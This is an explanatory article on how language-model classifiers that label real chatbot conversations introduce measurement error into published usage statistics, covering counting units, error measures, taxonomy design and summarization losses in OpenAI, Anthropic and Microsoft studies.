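# Measurement error when language models label real chatbot conversations

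## How conversation logs become percentages

Companies that run AI chatbots publish statistics about how people use them, such as the share of traffic that concerns paid work or health advice and how often users show signs of acute distress. Nearly all of these figures come from language models, the same kind of software that runs the chatbots, rather than from human readers. A model reads a large sample of real conversations and assigns each one to a category, and the company reports the fraction in each. A language model that does this under a fixed written instruction, or prompt, is a *classifier*. Its *taxonomy* is the set of categories it can choose from, with their definitions. Every classifier mislabels some of what it reads, so the published figure, the *measured share*, reflects both what happened in the conversations and the classifier's mistakes. Readers usually want to know the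 *prevalence*, the true share of messages or conversations that belong to the category.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025 were probably unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in a 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring series on AI use, that 17% of Claude conversations produced an explanation and 15% a document or report. Other researchers also use such percentages as data, so labeling errors carry over into their work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a series of message shares by topic and user group that runs to the third quarter of 2026, and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) releases the data under a license that permits reuse.

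### Why a machine does the reading

Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At ten seconds a message, reviewing one week's messages would take about 1.25 million people working full time for a week. In *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's system for analyzing Claude conversations, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give this sort of scale as one reason manual review is impractical.

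A percentage can be estimated without reading every message, so scale alone is a weaker argument for labeling with models than it sounds. A random sample of 5,000 messages would give a common topic's share to within a percentage point or two, and a small team could read that many. But a sample that size is too small to catch rare things or to follow many groups of users day by day. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a sample of 5,000 would include an average of 0.5 such messages.

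Privacy is the harder constraint. People share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots, and Tamkin and colleagues add that some of the material can distress the people who have to review it. Nobody on the research team behind *How People Use ChatGPT* saw a single user message; they saw only the labels. (The machine is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for a run over 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices.)

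Because the privacy rule bars people from reading the conversations, nobody can check whether the labels are right. Chatterji and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them, instead of on ChatGPT's own logs.

### The pipeline

The systems differ in detail, but nearly all of them sample the logs, strip out personal details, shorten the text, label it, and add up the labels.

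A percentage describes only the users and conversations that could have been sampled. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and then one message from each. They excluded people who had opted out of model training, people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Even with a perfect classifier, their percentages would not cover these groups.

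Personal details are removed next. OpenAI does this with a separate language model tool called Privacy Filter. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers, email addresses and ZIP codes before the researchers received any data. This protects users, but it could also delete evidence, because a company's email address may be the only clue that a request is part of someone's job.

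Pipelines shorten conversations either by truncating messages or by replacing the conversation with a summary. OpenAI's pipeline cuts each message at 5,000 characters because very long inputs might make label quality vary. It also includes the ten preceding messages, since a message such as "10 more" means nothing alone. Anthropic's system, Clio, uses a model to summarize the conversation in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) describes a system for the company's Copilot assistant that extracts only a summary of each conversation and identifies the topic and intent from that summary.

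A classifier then applies labels from a predefined taxonomy. OpenAI's work classifier, for instance, gives the user's last message one of two labels, depending on whether it seems likely to relate to work or employment. Its topic classifier assigns one of 24 categories, which the researchers then merge into seven. Anthropic (2026) similarly obtained the measures in its January Economic Index report by asking Claude specific questions about anonymized transcripts.

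Clustering, by contrast, groups the conversations first and defines the categories afterwards. Clio turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups summaries whose numbers are close together. Claude names each group after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then sorts the groups into broader ones. Analysts can therefore find uses that no one thought to ask about. But the category boundaries depend on the sample, which makes it harder to say what counts as a wrong label.

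The last step is aggregation, which is designed to leave out small groups. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports only aggregates over more than 200 users. Chatterji and colleagues average their topic shares over 28 days and weight the sample to match each day's total traffic.

A mistake at any of these steps affects the final percentage, but the percentage alone doesn't show where the mistake occurred. A label may be wrong because the classifier misread an accurate summary or because the summary itself was inaccurate. Tamkin and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of Clio's individual stages as well as the whole system.

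### What the percentage counts

A percentage can be a share of messages, conversations, sessions or users. A *message* is one thing a user typed. A *conversation* is a thread of messages and replies. A *session* is one continuous period of use, which may cover several short conversations or part of a long one, though not all companies use the word the same way. A *user* is, in practice, an account.

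The choice matters more than one might expect. Take a made-up log of four users:

- One writes 50 messages about code, in five conversations over two sessions.
- Another has two conversations about cooking, with four messages each, and one about a rash, with two messages. These fill two sessions, and the rash comes up in one of them.
- A third writes 30 messages in a single conversation about a job application, returning to it in three sessions. In one of those sessions, three messages ask about back pain.
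- The last sends ten messages in one session to get a letter translated.

Now ask how much of this use concerns health, and count a unit if any part of it does:

| Unit | Total | With health content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Conversations | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Sessions | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Users | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Every label in this example is correct, yet the answer ranges from 5% to 50%. It also depends on the rule for combining labels. If each conversation counts only under its main topic, the one that covers both back pain and a job application counts as a job application, and the conversation share halves to 10%. If each user counts only under their most frequent topic, the user share drops to zero. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* applies a rule of this last kind to language, defining a user's primary language as the one that accounts for the plurality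 of their messages.

Real figures show the same spread. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The suicide figures aren't comparable in this way because the definition changes along with the unit. The 0.15% of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit indicators.

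Heavy users account for much of this. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, used ChatGPT logs in which the median user had 427 conversations and the middle half of users had between 150 and 1,203. A user at the top of that range counts about eight times as much as one at the bottom in a percentage of conversations, but both count equally in a percentage of users.

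Even careful papers switch between counting conversations and counting messages. The abstract of *How People Use ChatGPT* attributes nearly 80% of all "conversations" to three topics, but the charts behind that figure show shares of messages. Sampling can also distort message shares. When a team draws conversations first and then one message from each, a message in a two-message conversation is a hundred times as likely to be selected as one in a two-hundred-message conversation. Weights that match each day's total traffic don't correct this imbalance within the day. So unless the underlying table or another weight corrects for length, the paper's figures are probably closer to shares of conversations than to shares of messages.

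Tamkin and colleagues state that their general usage figures come from a sample that weights all conversations equally, while their comparison of languages comes from one that favors long conversations.

All this means that comparisons between companies can easily mislead. Chatterji and colleagues compare their finding that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming with a figure of 33% for work-related Claude conversations from an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude figure covering only queries that might involve an occupational task. The ChatGPT figure also counts messages, while the Claude figure counts conversations.

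### One table, four error measures

Once the unit is fixed, the labels can still be wrong. Suppose careful human readers go through 1,000 conversations and decide which ones ask for health advice. Their verdicts serve as the *reference labels*, the labels that a validation treats as correct. A classifier then labels the same 1,000, with these invented results:

| | Readers: health | Readers: not health | Total |
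|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: health | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier: not health | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of true members that the classifier labels as members, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Some papers instead give *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate, here 95%. *Precision* is the share of items labeled as members that are true members, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

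*Kappa* measures how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. The classifier and the readers agree on 80 + 855 = 935 conversations, or 93.5%, which sounds excellent. But most conversations have nothing to do with health, so two labelers who assigned labels at random, each at their own overall rate, would agree often as well. They would both choose "health" in 0.125 × 0.10 = 1.25% of cases and both choose "not health" in 0.875 × 0.90 = 78.75%, which makes 80% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

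kappa = (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.68

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A classifier that always answered "not health" would agree with the readers on 90% of these conversations but have a kappa of 0.

The prevalence in the table is 10%, but the measured share is 12.5%. The classifier missed 20 health conversations and wrongly added 45, for a net surplus of 25. The measured share can be correct even when individual labels are wrong. If the classifier had wrongly added only 20 conversations, the measured share would have been 10%, with 40 conversations mislabeled.

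Precision and kappa also depend on how common the category is. If the same classifier labels 1,000 conversations of which only 10 concern health, it finds 8 of them and wrongly flags about 50 others. Precision falls to 14% and kappa to 0.22, although sensitivity and the false-positive rate are unchanged. OpenAI, which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in one in 10,000 messages, compares the problem to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

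### What a million conversations cannot fix

A percentage from a sample has two unrelated sources of error. *Sampling error* comes from chance, since another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. *Classification error* comes from wrong labels.

Labeling more conversations with the same classifier reduces sampling error but not classification error. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a measured share of 12.5%, that is about 2 percentage points for 1,000 conversations and 0.06 points for 1.1 million. The classification error, using the numbers in the table, is 2.5 points at either sample size. The smaller sample would give an interval of roughly 10.5% to 14.5%, which comes close to the true share of 10%. The larger one would give 12.44% to 12.56%, which is far more precise but lies more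 than 2 points above the true share.

Even in a large dataset, sampling error grows when researchers split the data into small groups, and it is largest when they describe single people. To limit this error in its user survey, Anthropic drew up to 20 sessions per respondent and dropped anyone with fewer than five. With five sessions, a person's share of automated use can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. The simple formula also underestimates sampling error when one person contributes many conversations, because those conversations tend to resemble each other.

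### Shares, differences and trends

Wrong labels can distort a single share, as when the classifier above turned 10% into 12.5%. Published reports also compare groups and track changes over time. For these comparisons, the size of the error matters less than whether it stays the same across groups and over time.

Some studies of conversation logs compare groups. Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared devices in 37.5 million Copilot conversations and found that health was the dominant topic on mobile phones at every hour. If a classifier has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups, its mistakes generally make the groups look more alike than they are. *Differential error*, in which error rates differ between the groups being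 compared, is more dangerous. For example, if people type more tersely on phones and the classifier labels terse messages less accurately, part of a gap between phones and desktops could come from classifier error alone.

Labeling errors can also distort a trend if the error rate changes between periods. A switch of classifier can't explain the rise in ChatGPT's non-work share from 53% to 73%, because Chatterji and colleagues labeled the messages from the whole period with one model, gpt-5-mini. But what people typed changed over that year, and the same classifier can make more mistakes on one year's messages than on another's. When the measurement tools change as well, that change can also affect the trend. OpenAI warns that its taxonomies and measurement methods for sensitive conversations will keep evolving, and that later figures may not be directly comparable with the ones it published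 in October 2025.

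## Choosing categories and drawing the lines between them

Whether a label is correct depends on how the categories are defined. Before researchers can count a classifier's mistakes, they have to decide which categories exist, how many a message can have, and where to put a message that fits none. These decisions can change a published percentage even when the classifier labels every message correctly.

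### The options in OpenAI's prompts

Chatterji and colleagues published most of the prompts behind *How People Use ChatGPT*. The prompt for identifying work-related messages offers two labels, with one example each. A request to rewrite an HR complaint is likely part of someone's work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples likely isn't. "Make this email more formal" might come from an office worker or from a tenant writing to a landlord, but the classifier must choose one of the two labels. The researchers also tried a version with an "uncertain" option and got qualitatively similar results, so the forced choice probably doesn't explain their main findings.

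Homework is a bigger problem. The prompt's wording, "doing some work/employment", doesn't make clear whether homework counts as work, though most of it is presumably labeled "not work". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used a prompt from Anthropic's Economic Index with separate labels for work, coursework and personal use in their four-country study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth of conversations. Many of their participants were college students, so the coursework share among all ChatGPT users may well be lower. But a taxonomy with only work and non-work labels can't measure that share, so reading OpenAI's 73% non-work figure as leisure would be a mistake even with a better classifier.

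A second OpenAI prompt sorts messages by what the user wants back. *Asking* covers requests for information or advice that will help the user understand something or decide. *Doing* covers requests for output that the model mostly creates, such as an email or a piece of code. *Expressing* covers messages that make neither kind of request. About 49% of messages were *Asking*, 40% were *Doing* and 11% were *Expressing*.

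Expressing is defined by what it excludes, so it includes both a confession of loneliness and a bare "ok, thanks". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead defined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added an "Other" label for the rest. The two studies' percentages for Expressing therefore refer to different categories.

OpenAI's topic prompt has 24 categories, two of which are escape options. The classifier should choose "other" when the request is clear but no category covers it, and "unclear" when it is hard to tell what the user wants. A high share of "other" would point to a gap in the taxonomy, while a high share of "unclear" would point to messages with too little information. The researchers merge both with questions about the chatbot itself into one group, Other/Unknown, so the published topic shares don't distinguish between the two problems. The prompt also describes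 "other" as something that "should be pretty rare". That could push awkward messages into the nearest named category and make the taxonomy look more complete than it is. (Even so, on test conversations the classifier chose the merged group more often than human labelers did.)

### Conversations with several requests

People often change the subject during a conversation, such as by asking for help with a spreadsheet and then asking what to cook. OpenAI's topic prompt handles this by instructing the classifier to choose the capability most relevant to the last message. This is the message the researchers drew at random, since the classifier receives only that message and the ones before it. The label would be data analysis if they drew the spreadsheet question and cooking if they drew the dinner question. Neither label describes the whole conversation, but the design doesn't require that.

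The rule doesn't help when a message contains two requests. "Translate this recipe into Spanish and tell me whether it's healthy" could be labeled translation, cooking or health. The classifier must still assign one label, so the statistics leave out the rest of what the user asked for.

Two studies can share a taxonomy, and even the text of a prompt, and still measure different things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same 24 categories and OpenAI's published prompt, but to limit cost they gave each conversation one topic based on its first five exchanges. A long conversation that starts with a spreadsheet and ends with a week of dinner plans would count as data analysis in their study. In OpenAI's, it would most likely count as cooking, because most of the messages that could be sampled are about food. To classify intent, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labeled every user message as Asking,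 Doing, Expressing or Other and gave the conversation the most common label, splitting it between labels when there was a tie.

### Seeking Information or Practical Guidance

Some boundaries are hard to draw even for one short message. OpenAI's seven broad topics include Seeking Information and Practical Guidance, which Chatterji and colleagues distinguish in a footnote. Seeking Information covers facts that should be the same for all users, such as the Boston Marathon qualifying times by age and gender. Practical Guidance covers answers tailored to the user, such as a workout plan that fits their goals and fitness.

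But the classifier doesn't apply this definition. It chooses from the 24 narrower categories, and the researchers group them afterwards. Tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas and health count as Practical Guidance, while specific facts, products and recipes count as Seeking Information. For many messages the two methods give the same answer. For these three invented ones they can differ:

| Message | Label under the footnote's definition | Label under the prompt and grouping |
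|---|---|---|
| "How do vaccines work?" | Seeking Information, since the facts are the same for everyone | Practical Guidance, since "How do black holes work?" is an example of tutoring |
| "I'm diabetic and my oven is broken. What can I make with lentils?" | Practical Guidance, since the answer depends on the user | Seeking Information, since it asks for a recipe |
| "What's a normal resting heart rate at 52?" | Seeking Information, since it is the same kind of fact as a qualifying time by age | Practical Guidance if labeled as health, Seeking Information if labeled as a specific fact |

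The heart-rate question is the hardest to label. The health category covers information as well as advice, so a careful labeler would probably choose it. But the specific-facts category covers facts typically found on websites, so choosing that wouldn't be a clear mistake. Small changes in wording also matter. The prompt gives "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of a specific fact, though it isn't obvious why explaining a farming method should count as information and explaining a black hole as teaching.

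This boundary affects the headline result that Practical Guidance was the most common topic, at about 29% of messages. Seeking Information had reached about 24% by mid-2025. Tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2% of all messages over the study period. If about a quarter of those were general explanations like the one about vaccines, moving them to Seeking Information would erase the five-point lead. The actual share is unknown, and recipes tailored to the user would move the other way, into Practical Guidance. The combined share of the two topics wouldn't change, so it is safer to quote than their ranking.

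### Several labels for one conversation

A longer list of categories allows more detail but also creates more boundaries. For work activities, OpenAI used the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a database sponsored by the U.S. Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. Its middle level has 332 activities, such as studying the details of artistic productions and monitoring inventories. The classifier must choose the activity that best fits the user's messages, or return −1 if the messages are unclear or unrelated to any activity.

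With so many options, several often fit equally well. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a short story. One person might label this as developing news, entertainment or artistic content, and another as writing material for artistic or commercial purposes. O\*NET puts these two labels in different groups even at its broadest level, which has 41 activities, so merging similar activities doesn't resolve this case. In the researchers' test, two human labelers agreed no better on the 41 broad activities than on the 332 narrower ones.

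*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used the same 332 activities to label conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, but allowed each conversation as many labels as fit. First, GPT-4o read the whole conversation and described the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of an O\*NET activity. The researchers then ranked all 332 activities by how close they were in meaning to these descriptions. Finally, GPT-4o judged whether each activity applied, 20 at a time, because tests showed that longer batches made it less accurate. A conversation unrelated to any work activity should get no labels.

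Allowing several labels per conversation avoids having to choose just one, but researchers must then decide how to count them. Suppose that one conversation is only about writing, while another involves writing, research and teaching. Writing occurs in 100% of these conversations. If each conversation could have only one label, writing's share would be 100% or 50%, depending on which label the second one received. Tomlinson and colleagues instead divide each conversation equally among its labels, so writing gets one whole conversation and a third of the other, or 67% of the total. They call this the *activity share*.

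When a conversation is divided equally among its activities, a wrong extra label reduces the share of every correct one. If the classifier wrongly adds a fourth activity to the mixed conversation, that activity gets a quarter of the conversation and each correct activity drops from a third to a quarter. Equal division also gives a passing question the same weight as the main task.

### What the user wants and what the AI does

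Tomlinson and colleagues used separate labels for the user's goal and the AI's action, which are easy to confuse. If someone asks how to fix a jammed printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment, while the AI's action is to explain or teach. A study could correctly count this conversation as repair work or as instruction, depending on whether it measures goals or actions.

The labels for the user's side and the AI's side rarely match. On average, conversations had about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's, and in 40% of conversations the two sets had no activity in common. The most common user goals involved learning and communicating, whereas the AI mostly provided, explained and taught. OpenAI's prompt covers only the user's side and requires direct evidence that the user is trying to carry out the activity. OpenAI's activity shares would therefore be of little use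 for judging which work AI can perform by itself, even if every label were right.

### Why programming is 4% in one study and 33% in another

Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but 33% of work-related Claude conversations, and the gap involves several of these choices. The Claude figure comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched over four million conversations to occupations and their tasks.

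Chatterji and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference: the studies cover different users, and the Claude study includes only possible occupational tasks. OpenAI's data give a rough idea of how much of the difference each reason could explain.

About 366,000 of the 1.1 million messages in OpenAI's sample, or 33%, were labeled as work. With work messages as the denominator, programming's share would be at most 4.2/33, or about 13%, even if every programming message was for work. That is three times the published 4.2% but still far below 33%. The comparison is only approximate, because a query that might involve an occupational task, such as a student's programming exercise, isn't necessarily part of someone's job.

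The mix of users could account for much of the rest. In a smaller sample of users whose occupations were known, Technical Help made up 37% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs, 16% from engineers and scientists, and about 8% from everyone else. Its share could easily reach a third on a chatbot that attracts many programmers. But OpenAI had no data on Claude's users, so this explanation is unproven.

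A third reason is that the categories don't match. Technical Help includes calculations and data analysis as well as programming, and it makes up about 7.6% of all messages, nearly twice the programming share. The Claude study's share also depends on what is counted. In a footnote, Chatterji and colleagues cite 37% of conversations for "computer and mathematical" occupations, and 30% or more of tasks for programming or IT. The choice of definition changes the result a great deal but doesn't explain the whole gap, and we can't tell from the two headline figures which company's users program more.

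### Fixed categories and discovered ones

All the taxonomies described so far were written before labeling began. A fixed list lets researchers repeat a measurement and compare the results, but it can only count uses that its designers thought of. Clustering can reveal other uses because it groups the conversations first and names the groups afterwards.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied both methods to the same data. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and collected 202,590 conversations from their ChatGPT histories. They sorted the conversations from each country into 500 small clusters based on the opening exchanges, then merged the clusters into 36 to 53 topics. One language model drafted names for the topics, a second model checked them, and the researchers reviewed the results.

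The discovered topics varied much more by country than OpenAI's broad ones. Health was the largest topic in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Nigerians often discussed current affairs, religion was a theme in Nigeria and Pakistan, and making money online was prominent in India and Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that OpenAI's taxonomy groups such uses into generic categories.

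The seven broad topics do hide some uses, since health falls under Practical Guidance and translation under Writing. But the 24 narrower categories include both, and the study itself used them to find that health had its highest share in Brazil and translation in Pakistan. OpenAI's taxonomy therefore captured these differences, and merging the categories hid them. Religion and online earning are better evidence for the criticism, since neither has a category of its own. Questions about prayer could be split among specific facts, tutoring and personal reflection, and readers could not regroup them however detailed the published data were.

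Categories discovered by clustering also have boundaries, and these are harder to inspect. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided where to stop merging clusters by looking at diagrams of them and aiming for about 50 topics. They later combined the topics into ten themes by matching keywords in the topic names, although some names matched several themes. In Brazil, health accounts for 9.2% of conversations as a single topic but 17.3% as a theme. Clustering can also miss some uses. Religion isn't among the themes for Brazil, yet the researchers describe a Brazilian user who pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation. Such conversations may be too few to form a group, or the software may have scattered them among other topics.

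### Naming values without a list

When no good list of categories exists, researchers can let the model invent its own labels. Huang, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Values in the Wild* (2025) to find out which values Claude expresses in conversation. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence the AI's response to a subjective question. For instance, if someone complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The definition concerns what a reader can observe in the response and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

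A classifier first filtered about 700,000 conversations, keeping the 308,210 (44%) whose responses required significant interpretation. All later percentages refer to this subset. "Helpfulness", for example, appeared in 23.4% of the subset, which is about 10% of the original sample, not counting any instances in the conversations that the filter removed.

Claude then wrote a short label for each value it identified, which produced 3,307 different AI values. The researchers clustered these into 266 groups, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal values. They edited the group names by hand.

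Free labeling avoids forcing values into an existing theory, but it can split one idea among several labels. The ten most common human values in the study include both "clarity", at 2.2%, and "clear communication", at 1.4%. Merging them would give a share between 2.2% and 3.6%, depending on how often both labels appear in the same conversation. When grouping labels, the researchers treat patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy as distinct values that belong to different settings. That is reasonable, but it means there is no single answer to how often Claude expresses autonomy.

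Using a different rule for each speaker causes a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues counted Claude's values whether it stated or implied them, but for privacy reasons they counted users' values only when stated explicitly. They found no AI values in 1.4% of conversations and no human values in 54.9%. As they point out, much of this difference could come from the definitions, so it doesn't by itself show that Claude brings values into conversations more often than users do.

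### Ambiguous category or mistaken classifier

If a classifier labels a question about vaccines as Practical Guidance and a person labels it as Seeking Information, a validation may count this as an error, just as it would if the classifier had labeled the question as a request for an image. The first disagreement comes from an unclear boundary between categories and the second from a misreading, so they need different remedies.

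Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to separate the two. They work with ordered scales, such as a four-point rating of a sentence's grammar. A label one step from the reference label is a *boundary error*, and a label two or more steps away is a *conceptual error*. To estimate how much of the error comes from the task, they give the classifier's instructions to two people who had no part in setting the reference labels. If these people also make many errors of a given type, the task is probably ambiguous in that respect.

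The calculation is simple. For each type of error, let *h* be the human error rate and *m* the model's. The part of the model's error that they attribute to the task is:

task-driven error = *m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*)

The model itself causes the remaining boundary errors. If people make boundary errors on 10% of items and the model makes them on 40%, the task accounts for 8 percentage points of the model's error rate and the model accounts for the other 32.

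Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 on four educational labeling tasks. GPT-5 made fewer errors, but the part of the error that came from the task itself differed by less than 1%. Changing the prompt also had little effect on that part. They conclude that better models and prompts reduce the model's own errors but can't remove the ambiguity of the task.

The conclusion is plausible, but the formula partly guarantees it. Suppose a new model halves the error rate in the example from 40% to 20% while the human rate stays at 10%. The task-driven part falls only from 8 to 6.7 points, while the model's part falls from 32 to 13.3. Nearly all of the improvement is attributed to the model regardless of which items it got right, and the formula doesn't require people and the model to make errors on the same items. The human rates also come from very small samples, with two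 graduate students labeling 20 items per task in the main analysis. These students made the most boundary errors on the tasks whose boundaries they had found least clear, which is more convincing evidence.

Chatbot topics have no natural order, so the method doesn't carry over directly: there is no set number of steps between cooking and translation. Researchers could instead decide in advance which categories count as adjacent. Chatterji and colleagues describe Seeking Information and Practical Guidance as conceptually adjacent, and their topic classifier's disagreements with people were concentrated between those two.

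Xu and colleagues recommend fixing boundary errors by adding examples that show where the line falls, and conceptual errors by rewriting the definition. In one case, 200 additional human-labeled examples substantially improved a model's accuracy at rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. But such examples can settle a boundary by convention. If OpenAI's prompt stated that every question about how something works counts as teaching, people and the classifier would agree more often about vaccines. The share of Practical Guidance would then depend on that convention, and readers would need to know it to interpret the number.

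## What is lost when conversations are summarized first

Even with well-defined categories, a classifier can only label the text it receives. In many pipelines that text is a summary or a shortened transcript, which may omit something the user asked for. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, is one such system. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that similar tools for summarizing and clustering text already existed, but later systems have drawn on Clio's design. For example, *Urania* (2025) adds a mathematical guarantee of privacy but arranges its summaries in a hierarchy much as Clio does.

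### Clio step by step

Clio first has a model answer questions about each conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues call the answers *facets*. Some are categories or numbers, such as the language of the conversation or a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning it is. Others are short summaries, such as the answer to "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The prompt for these summaries starts the answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", which steers the model towards naming a single request.

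An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, into *k* clusters, where the analysts choose *k* in advance. It places *k* center points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it lies halfway between two. (Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret, since they could help abusers judge how much activity would go unnoticed.)

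After naming the clusters, Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes groups of about 40 similar clusters and proposes broader categories for them. It then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match what they now contain. Clio repeats this until the top level is small enough to browse.

Only the first step processes the conversations themselves. Anthropic used its cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, for that step, probably to save money. The step accounts for $45.00 of the estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. At the listed prices, it would have cost $540 with the stronger model that titles the clusters.

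The summaries protect privacy. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found identifying information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. But even a good summary can drop a detail that a later classifier needs. In one example that Tamkin and colleagues took from the public WildChat collection, a user pasted in a question about the American colonists' grievances against England, followed by "(1 Point)". The summary reasonably describes this as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies' history. But it omits the "(1 Point)", which was the best evidence that the question came from a graded quiz, so a classifier given only the summary can't use it to separate coursework from curiosity.

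### What Anthropic's reviewers checked

Tamkin and colleagues had people compare 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were chosen at random, and half had a last turn that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. With only 100 random conversations, the 7% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%.

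Most of the failures involved long conversations about several topics. The summaries sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and typically kept the more harmful ones. The prompt may have contributed to this by stressing specificity about potentially harmful conversations. That emphasis makes sense for a safety team, but in usage statistics, someone who asks for a cake recipe and then for help with a phishing email would probably count under phishing alone. This would overstate how common harmful topics are relative to harmless ones.

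The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as a request to analyze a stock being placed in a cluster about business case studies. The paper's examples of right and wrong assignments are summaries, so the reviewers may have judged the summaries and not the conversations. If so, they would have missed any conversation placed in the wrong cluster because its summary was incomplete.

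The two figures can be multiplied only if the 97% applies to conversations with accurate summaries and "accurate" means the same thing at both steps. In that case, about 90% of random conversations (0.93 × 0.97) get through both steps correctly. Some errors also do no harm, since a conversation in the wrong small cluster can still end up in the right broad category. Tamkin and colleagues did test the steps together, but on artificial conversations, where Clio recovered the right broad topic 94% of the time.

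### Why later steps can't repair an omission

Suppose two people ask for help with a spreadsheet, and one of them also asks about back pain. If both summaries read "The user asked for help with a spreadsheet formula", the later steps can't distinguish the two conversations. A better classifier wouldn't help, because it would receive the same text for both.

A reviewer could reasonably call both summaries accurate. The second has enough detail for researchers who want to find the main topic of each conversation, but it will cause an error if they want the share of conversations that include a health question. So a summary accuracy of 93% doesn't mean that 93% of summaries contain what a particular classifier needs.

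Omissions are also harder to spot than false statements. A reviewer can check a false statement against the conversation, but missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They change one fact in the source, leave the summary as it was, and use a language model to measure how much less probable the summary becomes. The drop should be larger if the summary covers that fact. They call the approach promising but unfinished.

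The effect on sensitivity is easy to calculate. Take 100 conversations in which a health question is a secondary request, and suppose the summaries keep it in 80 of them. If the classifier detects 95% of the ones that remain, it finds 76:

sensitivity = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

The summaries lost 20 of the health questions and the classifier lost 4. Researchers who tested the classifier only on summaries would measure a sensitivity of 95% and might try to improve the classifier instead of the summaries. A perfect classifier would raise overall sensitivity to 80%, while summaries that kept 90% of the health questions would raise it to 85.5% with the same classifier.

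The 95% figure applies here only if it was measured on similar cases. A summary that mentions back pain briefly is harder to label than one that is entirely about back pain. If the test set consisted mostly of the second kind, the real figure for secondary requests would probably be lower.

Summarizing lowers sensitivity more for some topics than for others. Suppose that summaries always keep the main request and that the other figures stay the same. Overall sensitivity would then be about 89% for a topic that is the main request in 70% of the conversations where it comes up, and about 82% for one that is the main request in only 30%. A ranking of topics based on summaries will therefore tend to understate topics that people usually mention in passing.

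Clio can already work around this by having a model read the full conversation and answer a yes-or-no question about it before anything is summarized. Before the 2024 elections, Anthropic used this to find conversations that related to US politics "even if only loosely". A similar question about health could catch the back pain, and analysts would still see only the totals.

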